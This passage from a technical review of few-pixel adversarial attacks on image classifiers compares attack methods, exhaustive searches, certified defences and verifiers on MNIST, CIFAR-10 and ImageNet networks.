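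The difference in unit can't explain the preprint's results on two ImageNet ResNets. At 50 pixels, σ-zero leaves 8.1% of images correct on Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 and 6.9% on Wong and colleagues', which is level with GRS and better than any single member of sAA. At ATOS's ImageNet ratio of 75%, the difference in unit alone would leave about 11% correct on both. σ-zero must therefore search better than the members of sAA on these networks, by enough to make up for minimising the wrong unit. This is possibly because it adjusts all features together in small steps, for which the gradient is more accurate than for a complete change to one pixel.

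AttackBench, a 2025 benchmark of more than 100 gradient-based attacks, supports the case for σ-zero among gradient attacks. Three of its designers also designed σ-zero. According to Cinà and colleagues, σ-zero clearly beat all the other ℓ0 attacks on nine further robust models and nearly matched the combined result of all the attacks tested.

AttackBench covers only gradient-based attacks, and several of these combined can miss adversarial examples that another kind of attack finds. At 20 pixels, sAT classifies 73.6% of images correctly against both versions of Sparse-PGD together, more than twice as many as against Sparse-RS alone.

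## How close are the reported counts to the true minimum?

An attack gives only an upper bound on an image's minimal count. The direct way to find out how much lower the true count is would be to try every smaller change. This is easy for one pixel and soon becomes impossible. The table gives the numbers for one CIFAR-10 image when each channel of a changed pixel takes its lowest or highest value, and the time for a computer that classifies 10,000 pictures a second:

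| Pixels changed | Sets of pixels | Colourings per set | Candidates | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 8 | 8,192 | under 1 second |
| 2 | 523,776 | 64 | 34 million | 56 minutes |
| 3 | 178 million | 512 | 9 × 10¹⁰ | 106 days |
| 5 | 9.3 trillion | 32,768 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | nearly a million years |

Checking every pair of pixels is practical, so an exhaustive search could determine how many images in a small sample flip when one or two pixels are set to extreme values. An exhaustive search on ImageNet is far from practical, because a 224×224 image has about 4 × 10⁷⁵ sets of 20 pixels, and allowing eight colours for each pixel gives about 5 × 10⁹³ candidates.

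### Why extreme colours don't settle the matter

Even a complete search over extreme colours gives the true minimum only if the model is linear. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows that, for a linear function, a changed pixel does the most damage when each of its channels is at one end of its range, so intermediate colours never help.

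A neural network can have a margin that dips in the middle. Suppose it depends on the brightness v of one grey pixel like this:

m(v) = 0.6 · |v − 0.5| − 0.1

The margin is 0.2 when the pixel is black or white, but −0.1 when it is mid-grey, so a search that tries only black and white would miss the flip. Two ordinary neurons can produce this pattern. Such cases seem rare on MNIST, where the exhaustive one-pixel study found that a pixel that can flip the image usually does so over a wide range of brightness, but that study covered only three networks.

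### What one attack finds and another misses

If an attack always found the minimum, no other attack could flip an image that it missed at the same pixel budget. The results in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* show that current attacks do not always find it. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with 20 pixels, sAA leaves 17.6% of images correctly classified and GRS leaves 17.2%, but only 15.0% withstand both. Out of 1,000 images, GRS flips 26 that sAA misses, and sAA flips 22 that GRS misses. On XCiT with 50 pixels, sAA leaves 28.4%, GRS 26.4% and the two together 23.4%, so sAA missed at least 50 images that can be flipped within that budget.

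The ResNet-50's robust accuracy under sAA falls by 15 points between 20 and 50 pixels. At that rate, sAA would need about 25 pixels to match what the two attacks achieve together with 20. On XCiT, it would need about 68 pixels to match their combined result with 50. Relying on sAA alone therefore overstates the number of pixels needed by at least about a quarter.

The overlap between the attacks also gives a rough estimate of how many images both of them miss. If their failures were independent, that number would be:

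(flipped by GRS only × flipped by sAA only) / flipped by both

Assuming these networks' usual accuracies on unmodified images, this comes to about one image in 1,000 on the ResNet-50 and four in 1,000 on XCiT. Both estimates are probably too low, because the failures aren't independent. An image that only a handful of pixel sets can flip is hard for any search. GRS and Sparse-RS, a member of sAA, also accept only improvements, so they can get stuck in similar places.

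Getting stuck seems to be part of the problem. The preprint compares two 10,000-step runs of an earlier version of GRS, from different random starts, with one 23,000-step run. The two shorter runs flip more images in 9 of 13 CIFAR-10 tests, despite using less computation. Across all 13 tests, sAA and the final version of GRS differ on 718 of 21,000 results (3.4%).

### Bounds from both sides

More attacks can lower an upper bound, but only an argument that covers every possible change within a budget can give a lower bound. L0-TRE, the tool that *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* introduced in 2018, tries to bracket the minimal count of an ordinary network from both sides:

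1. It takes every set of t pixels, starting with t = 1, and tries a grid of values for each set. For each one it records the values that most reduce the network's confidence in the correct label.
2. It ranks the sets by this fall in confidence. If the change at the top of the ranking doesn't flip the label, the tool concludes that no change of t pixels can, and raises the lower bound.
3. For the upper bound, it applies the ranked changes on top of one another until the label flips, then undoes those that turn out to be unnecessary.
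4. It repeats the process with t + 1 pixels.

On 5,300 MNIST images shrunk to 14×14, the midpoint between the average lower and upper bounds on the minimum was 1.97 pixels after the first round and 2.1 after the third. For one difficult image, the upper bound started at 27, and testing pairs of pixels narrowed the gap from 26 to 1.

Testing every combination on a full-size MNIST image, with four values per pixel, takes 3,136 trials for single pixels, 4.9 million for pairs and 5.1 billion for sets of three. This growth is probably why the experiment on full-size images stopped at pairs.

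L0-TRE's best-known figure, 2.62 pixels on CIFAR-10, is an average of upper bounds on the true minimum, like the counts from any other attack. The tool changed that many pixels on average to flip 1,000 test images on one network, with the search stopped after the first round. At that stage, its lower bound can establish at most that changing one pixel isn't enough.

The tool also ran on five ImageNet networks, using a single image. For AlexNet, the lower and upper bounds met at 2 pixels. For VGG-16, the reported figure of 15 is only the midpoint of a wide interval, because this run also tested only single pixels.

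The "provable" lower bounds are not fully secure, because the tool checks only the points on its grid, which were 0.25 apart in the MNIST experiments. The proof assumes that the network's output can't change faster than some constant K. For a single pixel, this still allows the output to change by up to K/8 between grid points without the tool detecting it.

The ranking can also miss a flip, because L0-TRE tests only the change that most lowers confidence in the correct label. Suppose the network starts with 90% confidence in the correct label. Changing one pixel lowers this to 40% and spreads the rest evenly over nine other labels, so the label stays correct. Changing another pixel lowers it only to 45% but gives a single rival 50%, which flips the label. L0-TRE would test only the first pixel and wrongly rule out a one-pixel flip, so its lower bounds are better read as careful estimates.

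### Classifiers built to carry a guarantee

Levine and Feizi obtain firmer lower bounds by changing the classifier. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, they repeatedly hide most of the image at random and have a base network label what remains. The final label is the one the network gives most often.

The proof rests on how seldom a few changed pixels are visible. Suppose that each vote uses s randomly chosen pixels out of d, and that an attacker changes r pixels. Whenever the s visible pixels include none of the changed ones, the base network sees exactly the same input as before and gives the same vote. The share of votes that can change is therefore at most

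1 − C(d − r, s) / C(d, s)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. For example, if each vote on an MNIST digit uses 50 of the 784 pixels and the attacker changes 8, at most 41% of the votes can change. A label that starts with more than 91% of the votes keeps more than half, whatever the attacker does. In practice the classifier estimates the vote shares from a limited number of random samples, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

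Levine and Feizi's method, which hides pixels, gives a median certificate of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet. A concurrent method that adds random noise instead certified 4 and 1. When Levine and Feizi attacked their own MNIST classifier, the median image withstood changes of up to 31 pixels. The true median for this kind of classifier is therefore probably between 8 and 31, a range too wide to show whether the proof or the attack is closer to it. Jia and colleagues (2022) later published what they call almost tight certificates, which cover a classifier's top few predictions.

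These guarantees hold only for the voting classifier, which must run its base network many times to label one picture and loses about 2.3% in accuracy on MNIST. The 16-pixel guarantee on ImageNet does not bound the number of pixels that must change to flip a ResNet-50 that takes the whole image as input.

### Exact proofs for small networks

Calzone, a verifier from 2023, and its successors prove lower bounds on the minimum pixel count for networks used in the ordinary way. A proof for four pixels on an MNIST digit has to cover 1.6 × 10¹⁰ sets of pixels, and each extra pixel multiplies that number by more than 100. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, explain how to avoid checking each set separately. If no change to a group of 34 pixels can flip the label, no change to any four pixels inside that group can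 either. The verifier therefore only has to check enough large groups that every possible set of four lies inside at least one of them.

For example, if an image has seven pixels, numbered 1 to 7, and an attacker may change two, there are 21 possible pairs. Each pair is contained in one of these seven groups of three: 123, 146, 157, 247, 256, 345 and 367. Proving that no change to the pixels within any of these groups can flip the classifier therefore proves the same for all 21 pairs.

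To test a group, the verifier lets the group's pixels take any valid value and computes guaranteed bounds on the margin layer by layer, replacing each neuron's nonlinear response with straight lines above and below it. If the lower bound is positive, no change to those pixels can flip the label, even with intermediate colours. If the bound is too loose to decide, the verifier splits the group into smaller ones. Once the groups are no larger than the pixel budget, it uses mixed-integer programming, which is exact but slow.

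CoVerD, the verifier that Shapira and colleagues built on Calzone, chooses group sizes to save time. In one run on an MNIST image with a budget of four pixels, it used 292,561 groups averaging 34 pixels and finished the proof in 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs. Groups averaging 41 pixels would have required fewer than half as many, but the limits prove a group of that size safe only 66% of the time, compared with 94% at 34 pixels. CoVerD also proved some images safe against six pixel changes within 42 minutes, but over a quarter of its hardest tests, with five or six pixels, did not finish within five hours.

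Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen then tightened the limits. The earlier calculation assumed that all 34 pixels in a group could change at once, although the attacker can change only four. Adding up only the four largest effects made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest tests.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest verifier on 13 networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The verifier can also settle broader cases, such as "at least two of the five changed pixels lie in this group", and one such proof can replace many narrower ones. With five pixels and a limit of 30 minutes per image, it proved 641 of 740 test cases, compared with 375 for the tightened CoVerD and 100 for the original. Part of the gain comes from processing many cases at once.

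Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero on the grey images and set aside those that it flipped within the budget. The proofs for the remaining images therefore also show how much the attack missed. These are the results for four of the networks:

| Network | Neurons | Pixel budget | Correctly classified images | No flip known | Proven safe | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (afc1) | 512 | 3 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 0.3 s |
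| | | 5 | 100 | 57 | 52 | 18 s |
| | | 6 | 100 | 46 | 29 | 54 s |
| MNIST, convolutional (bcv2) | 3,604 | 3 | 94 | 84 | 84 | 9 s |
| | | 5 | 94 | 67 | 67 | 49 s |
| | | 6 | 94 | 62 | 55 | 131 s |
| MNIST, convolutional (bcv4) | 34,688 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 793 s |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional (bcv5) | 4,852 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 302 s |

On 11 of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, σ-zero missed no flips at three pixels. The verifier proved that none existed in the 940 cases where the attack had failed to find one. The verifier left 10 of 849 cases unresolved at four pixels and 279 of 646 at six. In those cases, σ-zero may have missed a flip, or the verifier may have needed more time to prove that none existed.

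The median for afc1, a network trained to resist pixel attacks, is exactly 6, because at least 52 of its 100 images need six or more pixels and at least 54 flip with six or fewer. On bcv2, 55 of the 94 correctly classified images need at least seven pixels, so the median is at least 7. CornerSearch's median of 7 came from a different network, but these proofs show that MNIST medians of that size can be true minimums rather than the result of weak attacks.

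There is much less evidence for colour images. For bcv5, the CIFAR-10 network, Deng and colleagues took the known flips from earlier work because σ-zero counts features, not pixels. Of the nine correctly classified images, four flip within three pixels, four provably don't, and one is undecided, so we don't know whether the median is above three. bcv5 is also far smaller than the networks in the attack comparisons. A typical ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 has 65,536 neurons in its first layer alone, almost twice as many as the largest network that FocusBranch handled in full.

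## What do the counts say about sensitivity to single pixels?

On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, changing 3 of the 1,024 pixels flips most of the correctly classified images. This suggests that some single pixels have a large effect on the margin, and a short calculation confirms part of it. Suppose the original margin is m and the attacker changes k pixels one after another. Together the k steps take the margin from m to below zero, so:

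largest single step > m/k

If changing three pixels one at a time flips the classifier, at least one change must lower the margin by more than a third of its original value. If it takes 20 pixels on ImageNet, at least one change must lower the margin by more than a twentieth, although each pixel is 0.002% of the image.

The size of a step can depend on earlier changes. Suppose an image has a margin of 1, and changing pixel E or F alone lowers it by 0.1, but changing both lowers it by 1.2. If E is changed first, changing F then lowers the margin by 1.1. This second step is large even though each pixel alone has little effect on the original image's margin.

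A low count also doesn't measure how much the other pixels matter. Two linear networks could each have a margin of 1. In the first, three pixels can lower the margin by 0.4 each and the rest by almost nothing. In the second, every pixel can lower it by 0.4. The minimal count is 3 for both, but a random set of three pixels flips the image once in 178 million tries on the first network and every time on the second. Attacks pick the worst pixels and colours, so distinguishing such networks requires tests on pixels chosen some other way.

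### Random pixels

Su and colleagues compared their evolutionary one-pixel attack with a random search on the noisier Kaggle version of CIFAR-10. On each try, the random search gives one random pixel a random colour, and it succeeds on an image if any try changes the network's label. It succeeded on 49.70% of the images for AllConv, 41.72% for Network in Network and 15.57% for VGG16, compared with 63.53% to 71.66% for the evolutionary attack. They concluded that pixels that can change the label are quite common for AllConv and Network in Network, but not for VGG16.

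Estimating how common sensitive pixels are requires knowing the number of tries, and the study reports two figures. Its description of the method gives 100 random changes per image, but a later sentence gives 80,000 evaluations for both the random search and the evolutionary attack. The 80,000 figure doesn't match the evolutionary attack either, which makes at most 40,400 trials for each target class.

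If every try has a chance p of changing the label, then n tries succeed with a chance of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the observed success rate S gives:

p = 1 − (1 − S)^(1/n)

This is the lowest average chance that fits the result. Some real images are easier to flip than others, and such a mixture needs a higher average chance to produce the same success rate.

| Network | Random search, success rate | Lowest average chance per try, if 100 tries | Lowest average chance per try, if 80,000 tries |
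|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 49.70% | 1 in 146 | 1 in 116,000 |
| Network in Network | 41.72% | 1 in 186 | 1 in 148,000 |
| VGG16 | 15.57% | 1 in 591 | 1 in 473,000 |

The AllConv result corresponds to an average of at least seven pixels per image that flip the classifier whatever colour they are changed to if the attack gets 100 tries, but successful changes could be extremely rare if it gets 80,000.

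The lower number of tries is more plausible. With 80,000 tries, random search would test about 78 colours at each pixel. Even if an image had only one vulnerable pixel, and only one colour in 50 worked there, the search would succeed 79% of the time. That would make it hard to explain why random search succeeded on only 15.57% of the VGG16 images when the evolutionary attack succeeded on 63.53%.

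The random-search rates also include images that the network misclassified before any pixel was changed. VGG16 misclassifies 16.7% of unmodified images, so these could account for its entire 15.57% rate. If the published accuracies hold for this sample, random search must have flipped at least 41% of the correctly classified images on AllConv and 33% on Network in Network. Su and colleagues give no random-search results for the original test set, where their one-pixel attack succeeded less than half as often as on this sample.

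Vargas and Su (2020), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, ran the one-pixel attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 samples. Excluding images that the network had already misclassified, the attack succeeded on 59% for LeNet and 33% for a ResNet. They then took the original version of each vulnerable image and made the same colour change at one random position, instead of taking the best of many. This flipped only 4.9% of these images on LeNet and 3.1% on the ResNet.

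On average, a vulnerable image therefore has about 50 positions where that particular change works on LeNet, and 32 on the ResNet. The attack found no vulnerability in most images on the ResNet. Across all images, changing a random pixel to a colour known to work elsewhere flips the classification of about 3% on LeNet and 1% on the ResNet.

### Random sets of pixels on larger images

*Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) compares evolutionary and random searches that change the same number of pixels in ImageNet images. It uses 100 correctly classified images for each of six models and changes 4, 9 or 16 pixels. Each search tests 300 candidates in each of 100 rounds, or 30,000 per image. The evolutionary search builds on its best candidates, while the random search draws new candidates every round.

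Evolving the attacks helped a lot on the four multimodal models, which label a picture by matching it to captions, but much less on the two ordinary classifiers, the convolutional networks ResNet-50 and VAN. The two best evolved attacks beat the weaker evolved attacks by about 5 percentage points on ResNet-50 and less than 2 on VAN, and random attacks did about as well as the weaker evolved ones.

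On ResNet-50, this probably reflects a weak evolutionary search more than the effectiveness of random pixels. The best evolved attack with a chosen target succeeded on at most 45% of the images, and accepting any wrong label added only about 5 points. Sparse-RS, the random search that keeps improvements, flips roughly three quarters of a standard ResNet-50's correctly classified images with 20 pixels and only 10,000 trials. The evolutionary search has to adjust 80 numbers at once to change 16 pixels, much like the extended one-pixel attack that did so badly on MNIST.

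The strongest random result came from changing a connected 4×4 patch on ALIGN, a multimodal model with a convolutional image network. For 85% of the images, at least one random patch led to a wrong label. With 30,000 tries per image, an average chance of only about 1 in 16,000 per patch is enough to produce this result, so a single random patch could still almost always leave the label correct.

### Testing every pixel

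Testing every pixel in an image shows how many of them can each change its classification alone. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, tested all 784 pixels in ten MNIST training images, one for each digit. Their small network had four layers of ten neurons and an accuracy of 92%.

The test relies on each hidden neuron outputting zero when its weighted sum is negative. As long as the same neurons stay active, the network is linear, and a constraint solver can determine whether any valid brightness of a given pixel changes the label. The solver doesn't search for label changes that involve switching a neuron on or off, so its counts are lower bounds.

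| Digit in the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels that flip it alone | 25 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 36 | 1 | 47 | 2 | 3 |
| Flipping pairs, out of 741 tested | 548 | 198 | 48 | 93 | 260 | 463 | 287 | 651 | 111 | 171 |
| Flipping pairs with no pixel that flips it alone | 60 | 87 | 10 | 55 | 114 | 100 | 186 | 75 | 36 | 96 |

All ten images have a minimal count of 1, but the number of pixels that can each flip an image on their own ranges from 1 to 47. The minimal count doesn't show this difference. Of the 7,840 pixels tested, 126 (1.6%) can flip their image alone, and most of those are in the images of the 0, the 5 and the 7.

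These images are far more vulnerable than those in *AESOP*, the exhaustive search on three accurate MNIST networks, where changing one pixel rarely changed the predicted class. The small, less accurate network probably explains most of the difference, though ten images are too few to estimate how often a one-pixel change flips the prediction.

The pairs come from the 39 pixels in each image that Gopinath and colleagues ranked as most important. Of the 2,830 pairs that flip an image's classification, 819 (29%) contain no pixel that the solver could use alone, so the flip depends on the combined moderate effects of both pixels. In the image of a 6, only one pixel flips the classification alone, but 287 of the 741 pairs do.

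### How large the changes are

Successful one-pixel changes are usually large. Su and colleagues found that they averaged 123 to 145 brightness levels per colour channel on the Kaggle images and 158 for AlexNet on ImageNet.

For comparison, suppose the original channel values are spread evenly from 0 to 255. Replacing them with random values would change them by 85 levels on average, while moving each to the farther end of the scale would change them by 191 on average. The successful changes therefore tend to be larger than random ones but well below the maximum.

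The one-pixel changes may also be larger than necessary. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan report that in their random experiments, a fairly small change to the selected pixel was often enough to flip the classifier. Su and colleagues' later five-pixel attack also succeeded with much smaller changes, but because it spread the effect over more pixels, it doesn't show how small a one-pixel change can be.

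### Neighbouring pixels and the path through the layers

Changing a pixel next to a vulnerable one is much more likely to flip the classifier than changing a random pixel. When Vargas and Su moved a successful change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, it flipped 33.1% of the images on LeNet and 31.3% on the ResNet, seven to ten times the rate for random positions.

Vargas and Su conclude that the weak points are receptive fields rather than single pixels. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes a small block of neighbouring inputs, so a change anywhere in the block can affect the same neuron. They also cite the nearly equal rates on two very different networks as support.

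Receptive fields are a plausible explanation for the clustering, but the weights for neighbouring pixels can differ in size and even in sign, so changing one pixel need not have the same effect as changing the one beside it. About two thirds of the changes failed when moved, so the exact position still matters a great deal. The clustering could also arise because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and belong to the same part of an object. Repeating the test on a fully connected network, where every neuron in the first layer takes the whole image as input, would show how much of the clustering comes from receptive fields.

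Vargas and Su also traced how a one-pixel change spreads through the ResNet. They ran the original and altered images through the network and compared the outputs of each convolutional layer, which form a stack of grids called feature maps. At each position, they took the largest difference across the stack:

PMᵢ = max over k of |FMᵢ,ₖ − FM′ᵢ,ₖ|

Here FMᵢ,ₖ is the k-th feature map in layer i for the original image, and FM′ᵢ,ₖ is the same map for the altered one. In one successful attack, the difference started as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid. Some differences were close in size to the largest values in the original maps.

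Changes that fail to flip the label can spread through the network as far as those that succeed. In an image of a horse, one altered pixel affected the last layer at least as strongly as the successful attack had, but the network's confidence in "horse" fell only from 99% to 52%. In an image of an airplane, a change spread similarly and lowered the confidence from 100% to 99%. Averaged over many images, successful and failed changes produced about the same differences inside the network. A large disturbance therefore flips the label only if it favours a wrong class over the correct one.

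Confidence is a poor guide to how much the margin moved, however, because the softmax function, which turns the network's scores into probabilities, squeezes large margins into the last fraction of a percent. With only two classes, a fall in confidence from 99.9% to 99% means that the margin fell from 6.9 to 4.6. For the horse, with ten classes, the margin must have been at least 4.6 before the change and at most 2.3 after it. Changing that one pixel therefore removed about half of the margin or more, even though the attack failed.

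### What each pixel contributes during an attack

The mid-search tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also give the actual effects of restoring and changing single pixels. These are the average effects on the margin for four adversarially trained networks:

| Network | Restoring a changed pixel | Changing a pixel that the gradient ranks low |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained (Gowal) | +0.267 | +0.005 |
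| CIFAR-10, ℓ2-trained (Sehwag) | +0.362 | −0.013 |
| ImageNet, Salman ResNet-18 | +0.051 | +0.003 |
| ImageNet, Wong ResNet-50 | +0.061 | +0.006 |

On average, the pixels the search has already changed matter at least ten times as much as the low-ranked ones. On the standard CIFAR-10 network, restoring a changed pixel raises the margin by 2.38. This figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because networks differ in the scale of their scores.

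The contrast comes partly from the search, which keeps useful pixels and discards others for up to 1,000 steps. The averages near zero may also hide larger positive and negative effects that cancel out. The tests cover only images that had not yet flipped, so they leave out those that a few pixels flipped early in the search.

The preprint also estimates how often swapping a random changed pixel for a random unchanged one would lower the margin. This happens in about 1 in 500 swaps on the standard CIFAR-10 network, 1 in 55 to 1 in 110 on the nine robustly trained ones from RobustBench, and 1 in 6 to 1 in 19 on the ImageNet networks. To replace one of the few changed pixels on the standard CIFAR-10 network, a new pixel has to make up for an average loss of 2.38. Almost none can, as one would expect if the network's sensitivity were concentrated in a small number of pixels.

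### Slopes and full changes

The gradient at a pixel also measures sensitivity, but it is a poor predictor of the effect of a full change. In the preprint, the correlation between the predicted and actual change in the margin is 0.10 to 0.28 on the nine RobustBench networks for CIFAR-10, −0.09 on the standard CIFAR-10 network, and −0.21 to 0.04 on the five ImageNet networks. Even at 0.28, the prediction accounts for only about 8% of the variation between pixels.

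A gradient map, which researchers often use to show which parts of an image matter to a network, is therefore a poor guide to which pixels an attacker could use. When Gopinath and colleagues ranked pixels by brightness times gradient, which roughly predicts the effect of turning a pixel off, each of their ten images had a pixel in the top 21 that could flip the classification. This seems to show the opposite, but their solver only finds flips that leave the same neurons active, and under that condition the gradient is exact.

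Although the gradient predicts single changes badly, the effects of two swapped pixels nearly add up, with a correlation of at least 0.95 in the preprint's test. The two findings are compatible. Suppose that raising a pixel by v changes the margin by:

h(v) = −v + 1.2v²

The slope at v = 0 is −1, so the gradient predicts that a full change of 1 will lower the margin by 1, but the margin rises by 0.2. If a second pixel has the same effect and the two don't interact, their effects add even though the gradient mispredicts each one, so changing both raises the margin by 0.4.

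The preprint's test involves only two pixels at a time. A high correlation is also easy to get if restoring a pixel has a much larger and more variable effect than adding one, because restoring then mostly determines the sum. Still, the result makes it less likely that most successful attacks depend on pixels like E and F, which have almost no effect separately.

### A few large changes and many small ones

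A change to only a few pixels can still be large by other measures. The table compares two changes to a CIFAR-10 image, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. One turns three pixels from black to white, and the other shifts every feature by 8/255, a common limit in tests of small changes.

| Measure | Three pixels, black to white | Every feature, by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 3 | 1,024 |
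| Largest change to a feature | 1 | 0.031 |
| Sum of all changes | 9 | 96.4 |
| Euclidean length | 3.0 | 1.74 |

The three-pixel change has a smaller sum but a greater Euclidean length. Changing even one pixel from black to white gives a length of 1.73, almost the same as the dense shift of every feature. Most real pixels can't change that much in every channel, but the average changes in Su and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests imply lengths of at least 0.8 to 1.0, still about half that of the dense shift.

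On ImageNet the order can reverse, with the dense shift longer than the sparse change, because the dense shift's length grows with the number of features. At 224×224, shifting every feature by 8/255 gives a length of 12.2, while fully changing 20 pixels gives at most 7.7. The maximum for 50 pixels is about equal to the length of the dense shift.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because a network has so many inputs that many tiny changes add up to a large effect. Su and colleagues suggest that this accumulation may not be needed to explain why natural images are so sensitive, since changing one pixel can be enough. But their attack makes one large change, so it doesn't test whether tiny changes accumulate, and the same network could be vulnerable to both.

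In the linear model, if all features had equal gradients, the dense shift would lower the margin almost 11 times as much as the three-pixel change, because its changes add up to that much more. An image that withstands the dense shift but flips when three pixels change must therefore have more than 3.1% of its total absolute gradient in those three pixels, which make up only 0.29% of the image. In a real network, the full changes to the three pixels might instead have a larger effect than the gradient predicts.
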